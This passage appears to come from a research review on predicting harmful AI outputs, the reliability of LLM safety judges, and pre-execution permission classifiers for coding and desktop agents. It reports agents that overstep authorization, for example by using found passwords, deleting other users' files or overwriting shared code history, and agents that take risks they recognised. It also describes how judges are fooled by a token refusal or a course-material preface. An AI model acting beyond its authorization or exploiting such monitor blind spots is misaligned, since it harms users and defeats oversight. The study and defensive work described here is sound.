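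Activations from just before the reply were more useful. To compare detectors with the models' own refusals, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically about 4.5%. A simple detector called Latent Guard then caught 44% of the harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%.

Much of that advantage comes from how the researchers counted refusals. Their software searched replies for stock refusal phrases and counted everything else as an answer. When they audited 135 such answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or cleaned-up answers, or refusals in unusual words. When two models treated the same prompt differently, the detector's score for each model also tended to match what that model did. A detector like this can detect a model's hesitation, but it can't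 catch a harmful request that the model would answer without hesitating.

That is a flaw when detecting harmful prompts, but it could help in forecasting the response, which depends on what the model is about to do. A probe trained on response labels, such as ForeSight, can learn that an upcoming refusal means a harmless answer. Its developers would have to train it on varied wording and retrain it whenever the model changed.

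Outside researchers usually can't test such probes on closed models because they lack access to the activations. A company that runs its own model has that access, so this is less of an obstacle in deployment. The probes' weak transfer between datasets is a more serious problem, and for now it favors using them as a first stage that passes suspicious requests on for further checks, rather than letting them refuse requests on their own.

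### Estimating the chance of a rare harmful answer

Developers can estimate the best possible early score for a prompt by sampling many answers and counting the share that are harmful. A single answer can be misleading. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful queries without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each query once, always choosing the most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each query 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the queries got at least one harmful answer.

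Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples they need. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that produces harmful ones more often, then weight each answer to correct for the alteration. An answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give counts for a thousandth. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. An earlier paper on small models, Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), found importance sampling more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal numbers, and both more accurate than ordinary sampling.

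Hundreds of answers per query are too many for screening live requests, and an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the next. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each query in 25 ordinary ways. For one query, the most dangerous rewording raised Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Their method also requires the model's weights. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial models without needing their weights, but they estimated only the chance of overlong or repetitive replies to artificial prompts.

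A developer may also want to know how bad the worst query will be among many more than anyone can test. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* explains that with enough attempted jailbreaks, one is eventually likely to work, so a model that passes a small test may still fail after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a few hundred queries to tens of thousands. For each test query they estimate p, the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score:

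$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores. The score that one query in n should exceed then satisfies

$$\log \tfrac{1}{n} = a\psi + b$$

Suppose one test query in 100 has at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes it does so again with every further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have about a 0.2% chance of a harmful answer, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

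Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time.

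Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

A forecast of this kind can help a developer decide whether a model is ready for release, but it can't identify which request to block. It also depends heavily on ten test queries and assumes that later queries come from the same source. Unlike real attackers, the simulated users in these experiments never changed their requests after a refusal. The rewordings that Angell and colleagues tried show that a small change can matter a great deal.

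## How reliable judgment of a finished output is

Tests of early scores usually treat a judgment of the finished output as the truth. Mishra and colleagues used one language model to label responses, and ForeSight's developers used three that had to agree. If the judge is wrong, the test counts a correct early score as a mistake and an early score with the same error as correct.

### Agreement beyond chance

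Researchers have no independent record of which responses were truly harmful, so they check judges by comparing them with one another. The share of matching verdicts can mislead, because two judges who each call a random 95% of responses safe will agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the share of matching verdicts and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label, then

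$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. In the audit by Mishra and colleagues, the two people gave matching labels to 92.6% of the exchanges and had a kappa of 0.66. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that can be used for more than two judges.

Correcting for chance agreement can change the conclusion. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six language models judged the same answers. On 56 requests about subjects such as violence, crime and self-harm, their safety verdicts matched 92% of the time, and alpha was 0.60. On 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, their verdicts matched 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, because random labels in the same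 proportions would have matched about 75% of the time. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of this advice unsafe on the grounds that an AI should not give it. Much of the disagreement was therefore about policy, as it was for the borderline prompts in the Qwen Team's tests.

On more typical safety tests, AI judges often agree well with people. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a person and an AI judge labelled 185 responses with a kappa of 0.86. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a majority vote of five models had a kappa of 0.78 with the consensus of three people on 500 responses. The three people had a kappa of 0.84 among themselves, so ambiguous cases probably explain much of the disagreement. Automated judges can still differ substantially from one another. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three, including Llama Guard and WildGuard,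 and found kappas between 0.47 and 0.66.

Agreement between AI judges doesn't show that they are right. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) found that large models' ratings of harm matched one another but not the ratings of students or experts.

Agreement between human labellers also varies from study to study. In *Code Red!* (2025), three researchers labelled 1,000 answers to programming requests and reached kappas of 0.91 to 0.95, after discussing the definitions and some examples. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) deliberately collected borderline cases, and kappa on 225 of its prompts was 0.55.

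Experts don't always agree either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that each psychiatrist had a coherent approach. One put safety first, one cared most about keeping the person engaged, and one gave more weight to culture. Averaging their ratings could therefore produce a score that none of them would defend.

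*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement on a similar subject. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations using a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and a fixed rule turned their answers into ratings. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians, and 0.81 between their consensus and an AI judge that used the same form. This method resembles the structured ratings that did well in Meehl's literature. But the psychiatrists in the other study also had a rubric, so other differences, such as the clinicians' training and regular feedback, may help explain the better agreement. Bentley and colleagues work for the company that developed the test. Their results show that people can apply the form consistently, but they don't show that it identifies the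 replies that would hurt someone.

### What late judges get wrong

Some judges respond to how a reply sounds. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals and added a sentence or two before or after each one, leaving the reply itself unchanged. When a harmful reply opened with a token refusal, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.4%. A preface that presented the text as course material changed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts. For another guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, no addition changed more than 1.2% of the verdicts.

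Asking GPT-4o-mini three times and taking the majority verdict hardly helped, because most of its errors were systematic. A shorter grading prompt that told it to ignore tone and grade only the content reduced the 19.9% figure to 1.7%. Services can therefore test for this weakness and sometimes fix it just by changing the prompt. The weakness may also affect guards that judge partial responses, since much of their accuracy comes from the opening words.

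Harmless changes of format can have similar effects. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model retold responses as stories. A person gave the stories almost the same labels as the originals, but the miss rates of three automated judges rose by 12 to 24 percentage points. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) examines apologies, citations and length, which often accompany safe answers and so can sway a judge even when the content is harmful.

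Newer models still have this problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested AI judges on general tasks rather than harm. In its sentiment test, five models from 2026 changed 29 to 38 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 30 for GPT-4o. They did better on the bandwagon test, which measures the influence of majority opinion, where they changed 1 to 6 verdicts, compared with 15 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

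*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results. People labelled 6,642 replies to harmful requests, most of which used techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. One automated judge had already flagged every reply, but people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other automated judges were right only slightly more often than a coin flip. For some requests, they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

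These judges would do much better on ordinary traffic, because the selection left out the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. But a service that escalates flagged cases makes a similar selection, so its second classifier may do much worse on those cases than on a general benchmark.

Some harm takes expert knowledge to recognise. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an AI judge flagged more than 91% of the counselling replies that two domain experts considered harmful. Its kappa with the experts was only 0.33 to 0.39, which suggests that it also flagged many replies they considered harmless. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) also found that AI judges' safety ratings had poor reliability, and suggests that the models may lack the necessary expertise. Technical instructions are also hard to judge, because they can look dangerous but not work. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety*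 could count a reply as harmful even if its instructions would fail, as long as the model had tried to comply, so their labels measure compliance better than danger.

A judge that reads one response at a time can also miss a harmful plan spread over several responses, each of which may be harmless on its own. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which scoring the safety of each of an agent's skills separately did not capture their combined risk. Waiting to see the next output helps little unless the judge also has the earlier ones.

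Whether advice is safe can depend on who receives it. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) gives the example of a reply that is fine for most people but could worsen suicidal thoughts in someone with depression. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge rate health and financial advice on a seven-point scale. The same advice scored about 5 ("safe") on average when the judge knew nothing about the user, and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it had the profile of a highly vulnerable user. They didn't check these scores against human ratings, so the size of the drop is uncertain. When safety depends on the user, a prediction that uses information about the user could identify a risk that a judge of the finished output would miss without that information.

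### Knowing how things turned out

A late judge sometimes knows what happened after the response, for example that the police arrested the user. Psychologists have studied the effect of such knowledge since the 1970s. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group was told nothing about the outcome, and each of the other four was told that a different one had occurred. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) reports that people considered an outcome more likely after being told that it had happened, whether or not it really had. They also changed their views about which facts were relevant.

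Later attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) found the bias again in a close replication with 890 people. A related experiment with 608 people found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, part of an online atlas of replications. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists two failed replications of the 1975 paper alongside the successful one. One failed replication, with 431 people in Brazil, found no significant difference between the groups, and its combined comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations. The bias is probably real but may be small in some settings.

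Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew. In 1988, Baron and Hershey asked 20 people to rate decisions, such as whether to operate on a patient, that differed only in their outcomes. People rated the same decision higher when it had ended well. A sample that small could not show the size of the effect precisely. Each person also rated both versions, and some remembered their first rating and repeated it. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) avoided this by showing each of 692 people only one version. The bias appeared again, even though participants thought outcomes should not affect their ratings. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists this as the only replication.

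Knowing how things turned out makes it harder to judge whether the service was right to allow a request, because the reviewer should use only what the service knew at the time. A reviewer deciding whether the response itself is harmful should still read it, because the response is the evidence.

Suppose a service blocks requests with at least a 1% chance of harm and allows 1,000 requests that each have a 0.5% chance. About five of them will end badly. A reviewer who reads only those five may decide that they all looked suspicious from the start and that the threshold should be lower. To judge the decision fairly, the reviewer needs to compare the five with the other 995, ideally without knowing which are which. If about 0.5% of the whole group went wrong, the estimate was accurate. Whether 1% is the right threshold is a separate question, which depends on how much harm is acceptable to avoid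 refusing harmless requests.

The same problem can affect the labels used to test early scores. If annotators see a harmful response before they label the prompt, they may decide that the prompt was obviously harmful and fault a filter for missing signs of harm that the prompt didn't contain. Researchers can prevent this by collecting the prompt label first. The psychological experiments didn't use AI safety reviewers, so it is unclear how large the effect would be for them.

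### How wrong labels change an early score's results

Suppose 400 of 10,000 requests get harmful responses. An early score flags 320 of those requests and 192 of the other 9,600, so its recall is 80% and its precision is 62.5%. Researchers who don't know which responses are harmful test the score against an AI judge's labels. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports an audit of 855 responses in which an AI judge caught 95% of those a person considered unsafe and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the rest. With those error rates, the judge would label 812 of the 10,000 responses harmful, and 432 of those labels would be wrong.

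| Labels used in the test | Measured recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 80% | 62.5% |
| The AI judge, with errors unrelated to the early score's | 38.5% | 61% |
| The AI judge, with as many shared errors as possible | 63% | 100% |
| A different judge, whose only errors are the early score's 80 misses | 100% | 62.5% |

If the judge's errors are unrelated to the early score's errors, the early score appears to miss most of the danger, mainly because the judge labelled hundreds of harmless responses as harmful and the score correctly did not flag them. When the two make the same errors, the score's false alarms are counted as correct or its misses are not counted.

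In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this problem for radiology, where language models turn written reports into labels. If 10% of patients have a disease and the labels wrongly mark 10% of healthy patients as ill, a perfect diagnostic model appears to catch only about 53% of cases. In another example, a model with a true recall of 80% could appear to have a recall anywhere from 61.8% to 81.6%, depending on how its errors overlapped with errors in the labels. When the danger is rare, false alarms in the labels distort measured recall much more than misses do.

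Researchers who know a judge's error rates can correct its estimate of how common harm is. If m is the share of responses the judge flags, r its recall and f its false positive rate, the true share is

$$b = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

In the example, the judge flags 8.12% of responses, and the formula recovers the true 4%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the error rates from a sample that people have labelled. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also corrects for mistakes in the human labels, but assumes that people and the AI judge err independently. The formula can't identify which individual labels are wrong, so it doesn't correct the early score's measured recall.

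Label errors may exaggerate the benefit of waiting for the response. A guard that reads the response can make the same mistakes about it as the judge that labelled it, whereas a prompt filter cannot. The retrained Llama Guard's recall of 87.6% was measured on responses that an AI judge had labelled harmful. In the separate audit sample, the person who agreed most with that judge accepted about 85% of such labels. The guard may therefore have learned some of the judge's errors as well as how to recognise harm. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the guard's results with and without the response, but tests with independent human labels would show how much of the gap remains.

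### When a careful early score could beat a poor late judge

An early score can beat a late judge if the judge's errors add more to the Brier penalty than uncertainty about the response does. A perfect early score has a lower penalty than the mediocre late judge in the earlier Brier example when the chance of a harmful answer is below about 4% or above about 96%. At the low end, this advantage has limited practical value. If 1,000 requests each have a 1% chance of a harmful answer, the early score gives all of them 0.01 and can't pick out the ten or so that will go wrong, while even a mediocre late judge can.

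A danger score computed from the prompt alone is more likely to outperform a judge of the finished reply when that judge is easily swayed by wording. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini recognised 291 of 300 harmful replies, but only 235 when each began with a token refusal. Adding text to a reply can't change the prompt-based score. If such a score had flagged more than 235 of the corresponding requests, it would have caught more of the harm, though it might also have blocked many requests that the model would have refused.

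No published study seems to have set out to test whether a careful early score can beat a poor judge of the finished output. The closest evidence comes from numbers that Mishra and colleagues report but do not compare. Four of their retrained classifiers, given only the prompt, outscored four original classifiers given the full response, including Llama Guard. But the same AI judge labeled both the retraining data and the test data, and some of the original classifiers were built to detect malicious prompts rather than to judge responses. The one original classifier they did not outscore was WildGuard, which its developers had trained to judge responses. With the full response and no retraining on this data, it scored 0.615, higher than every early score in the experiment.

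## Scoring an agent's action before it runs

A service can hold back a finished answer until a judge has read it, but it usually can't hold back the effects of an agent's action. A guard can read the proposed command before it runs, but the effects appear only afterward, when the agent may already have deleted files or sent a password.

In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to remove leftover build files and rebuild a program, and the agent proposes the command "make clean && make". Which files the command deletes depends on instructions stored in the project. In one project it deletes only the leftover files, and in another it deletes the program's source code and its history. A guard that has only the request and the command receives the same input in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

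A pre-execution check typically receives the user's request, part of the session's history and the proposed command. It often lacks information about the state of the system, such as what a script contains or who owns a file. Randomness limits forecasts of a model's answer, but the same command on the same files usually has the same effect, so someone who inspected everything could often predict that effect. The accuracy of a check therefore depends heavily on which facts it receives.

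### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the third-party *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

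Most actions never reach the classifier. An allowlist lets Claude read and search files without a check, because these operations can't change anything. Claude can also edit files inside the project without a check, because version control lets the user inspect and undo the changes. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier. Auto mode also suspends any broad permission the user granted earlier, such as permission to run any Python script, because it would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

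The classifier is a language model, initially Claude Sonnet 4.6, that works in two stages. In the first stage, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the same model gets the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. When it blocks an action, Claude is told why and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

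Anthropic deliberately gives the classifier only the user's messages and Claude's commands, and withholds Claude's explanations and the output of earlier commands. An explanation might lead the classifier to conclude that the user had implicitly agreed, and a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included both kinds of text, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went too far, whereas Good's ideal decision-maker could never expect to do worse by reading more. Removing the user's messages too gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Withholding text also makes some actions harder to check. If a user says "cancel my job" and Claude proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up that ID or made it up.

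Anthropic measured the errors after each stage on three sets of actions:

| Test | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, Claude tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find. The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward.

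The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also reverses some correct flags. Of the 57 synthetic leaks that got through, the first stage missed 18 and the second released the other 39. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the project's shared history.

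If dangerous actions were rare, most blocks would be wrong, as in the earlier example with the same 0.4% false positive rate. But after a false alarm the agent usually only has to retry, so low precision does less damage than it would if each block ended the task.

The 17% is much less certain than the other figures. It corresponds to 9 misses in 52 cases. A common 95% confidence interval for a share p̂ of n cases, the Wilson interval, is

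$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The classifier missed 9 of 52 overeager actions, so the interval for its true miss rate runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. The interval for the synthetic leaks is 4.4% to 7.3%, but those aren't real cases. The intervals also account only for sampling error. Somebody noticed all 52 overeager actions, and the ones that nobody noticed may be harder to catch.

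Some of the information that a pre-execution check lacks can be looked up before the action runs. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when it had too little information about the user's systems. The classifier now receives the project's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether the destination is public or private before Claude uploads code. Anthropic made such changes after the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

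### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic also compared the classifier with human approvers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

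The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures imply the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Consistency gave the formulas in Meehl's literature much of their advantage over experts, and it seems to matter at least as much when someone has to approve dozens of commands in an afternoon.

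Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The classifier's 0.4% false alarm rate on real tool calls makes it unlikely that it did so, but that rate comes from a different set of commands. The testers also had none of their own projects at stake, and each saw only one planted command. The planted commands were obviously dangerous, while many real mistakes are less clear-cut. Anthropic sells the classifier and also commissioned and published the comparison, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

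The result applies to people clicking through routine requests. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, perhaps because they examine less routine proposals more closely or because plans need changing more often. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The testers and the classifier both judged each command before it ran, without knowing what it would do. The study is therefore strong evidence that a classifier can outperform an inattentive person at that stage, but it didn't measure how much either would have gained from seeing the result.

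Anthropic's data on real sessions come closer to measuring outcomes. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each, and the sample leaves out sessions that weren't flagged.

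### When the request doesn't state what is allowed

Independent researchers found much higher miss rates on a harder kind of task. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The 128 tasks involved canceling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files or code branches. Each task had a fixed set of items the agent was allowed to change. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. The correct answer allows the agent to delete only the user's own files.

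On these tasks, the checkers' verdicts had almost no detectable connection to whether an action was authorised. They approved 54% of unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex, and blocked 10% to 37% of authorised ones. In Codex and Qwen Code, they blocked a smaller share of unauthorised actions than of authorised ones, though the differences could be due to chance.

The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the output of earlier commands. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence stating the permitted scope, such as the owner and the part of the system, to each request and resubmitted the same recorded actions.

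| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | Scope stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which changing the threshold could not achieve. Claude Code's starting figure is 67% here and 54% above because its checker's verdicts vary between runs. In three runs on the same 24 actions, the checker missed 13, 10 and 16.

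Replacing each checker with a stronger model from the same company did not make up for the missing sentence. Misses did not fall in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, they fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the second-stage questions, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on another set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

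Seeing the output of earlier commands helped the models only when the scope was also stated. Across nine models, adding that output changed the average miss rate from 58% to 62% under the original requests, but reduced it from 9% to 2% with the scope stated. The effect was largest for commands that cancel a job by its number. Even if a checker knows that only the user's own jobs are allowed, the number doesn't show whose job it is. The models missed 60% of these cases when given the scope without the earlier output, and 4% when given both. Anthropic accepted this weakness when it withheld command output from its classifier.

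These miss rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the benchmark leaves the scope vague on purpose. The added sentences also came from the answer key, and real users may not state their rules so completely. But if a rule exists only in the user's head, seeing the result wouldn't help an automated judge much either. A log showing that the agent deleted a colleague's files doesn't show whether the user had permission to delete them. Asking the user beforehand would reveal that. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the scope stated, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action, so clear instructions prevented the errors without a check.

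### Single steps and whole tasks

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests guards, which check the actions of an agent operating a desktop computer before they run. It tests them on single actions and then on complete tasks. People labelled 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. A guard has to label each action given the user's instruction and the current screen. The best guard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of the actions correctly, and its published scores imply that it recognised about 70% of the unsafe ones.

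Its accuracy depended on where the danger came from. It correctly allowed all 49 actions from ordinary tasks. Another 58 actions came from tasks to which the researchers had added a hazard. In one, the user wanted only the YouTube visits removed from a browsing history that also contained other entries. On these 58 actions, the four guards tested were right only 43% to 57% of the time.

The researchers then had the best guard supervise an agent on 45 tasks with such hazards. Without the guard, the agent finished 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent again finished 28 safely, finished 15 unsafely and had to stop in two. The guard made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe. A difference of two tasks is too small to show much, and the models date from 2025. Still, 80% accuracy on separate actions gave very little protection over whole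 tasks. A task usually takes many steps, and one missed action can do the damage.

Guards can do much more when the request is harmful. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) added a pre-execution check to agents that had reusable instructions for common tasks. On three benchmarks of harmful requests, the share of runs with an unsafe action fell from 87% to 44%, from 31% to 7% and from 66% to 20%. On the third benchmark, the share of runs in which the agent completed the harmful task fell from 55% to 3%, so the check often stopped an agent after an unsafe action but before it finished the task. Accuracy on harmless tasks fell by 3 to 8 percentage points. The harmful requests were a strong clue that the check would not have had in OSGuard, where every request was innocent.

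A guard can judge each step of a task, or judge the whole record, called a trajectory, afterward. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained both kinds of guard in *AgentDoG2* (2026). The step guard receives the history and the proposed action but not the action's result. The table gives average accuracy and F1 for unsafe cases, using three benchmarks for each kind of guard.

| Model | Single steps before execution: accuracy | F1 | Whole trajectories: accuracy | F1 |
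|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's guards with 4 billion parameters | 94.7% | 87.5 | 80.6% | 76.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 85.4 | 75.7% | 70.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 83.8% | 61.8 | 78.5% | 80.1 |

Most scores for judging a step before it runs are higher than those for judging a whole trajectory, though GPT-6.1 Sol had a higher F1 on trajectories. As with guard models' scores on prompts and responses, the two sets of scores measure different tasks. One of the trajectory benchmarks averages 49 tool calls per case, and the judge has to find a violation anywhere among them, including harm that builds up from steps that look innocent separately. A step guard judges only one action.

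Much of GPT-6.1 Sol's low score on steps comes from how rare unsafe actions are. The published figures imply that one of the step benchmarks has about 108 unsafe actions among 2,670. Both GPT-6.1 Sol and the laboratory's step guard caught nearly all of them. But GPT-6.1 Sol also flagged nearly 400 safe actions, so only about 22% of its flags were correct. The step guard flagged about 30 safe actions, so about 78% of its flags were correct.

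### Agents that recognise a risk and take it anyway

Several studies have found that agents' knowledge of which actions are dangerous often fails to affect what they do, so a separate check may still be needed. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on 328 risky situations. The models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time from a short abstract description, and 60% to 88% of the time from the full record of the agent's actions. When they had to continue the task themselves, they acted safely in at most 26% of cases.

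These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Every situation was risky, so a model that always answered "yes, this is dangerous" would have scored perfectly on the first two tests. The situations also came from runs in which agents had already done something unsafe, so failures were overrepresented.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by pairing each dangerous task with a harmless version of the same task. In one example, an agent has to book a spa session for a client. According to one page, the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. According to another, the session is in a 40°C hot tub. Neither page is alarming by itself. In the harmless version, the water is at 32°C.

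The researchers showed models the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed. Models that could reason before answering said "stop" for 90% to 97% of the dangerous bookings and 9% to 15% of the harmless ones. When the same models operated the computer, they made 18% to 51% of the dangerous bookings. For 81% to 89% of those, they had answered "stop" when asked. Some wrote down the conflict in their reasoning and then confirmed the booking.

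Claude and GPT models made the dangerous booking in at most 3.6% of runs, but they completed only 24% to 84% of the matching harmless tasks. The models sometimes stopped for no good reason and sometimes ran out of steps.

The gap between judging and acting has at least two explanations. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) attributes many failures to agents that act before they have finished investigating. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) found that a model's internal state still contains information about safety while it chooses an action, but that this information has little influence on the choice. Altering the internal state in ways that strongly changed the model's stated verdict changed its choice of action much less.

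The same model can be more useful as a judge than as an agent. Tang and colleagues had a second copy of each model review the proposed action, using an abstract description of the situation. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of safe outcomes from 18% to 80%, compared with 55% when they only told the agent to be careful. These scores measure only safety, so a reviewer that rejected every action would also score well.

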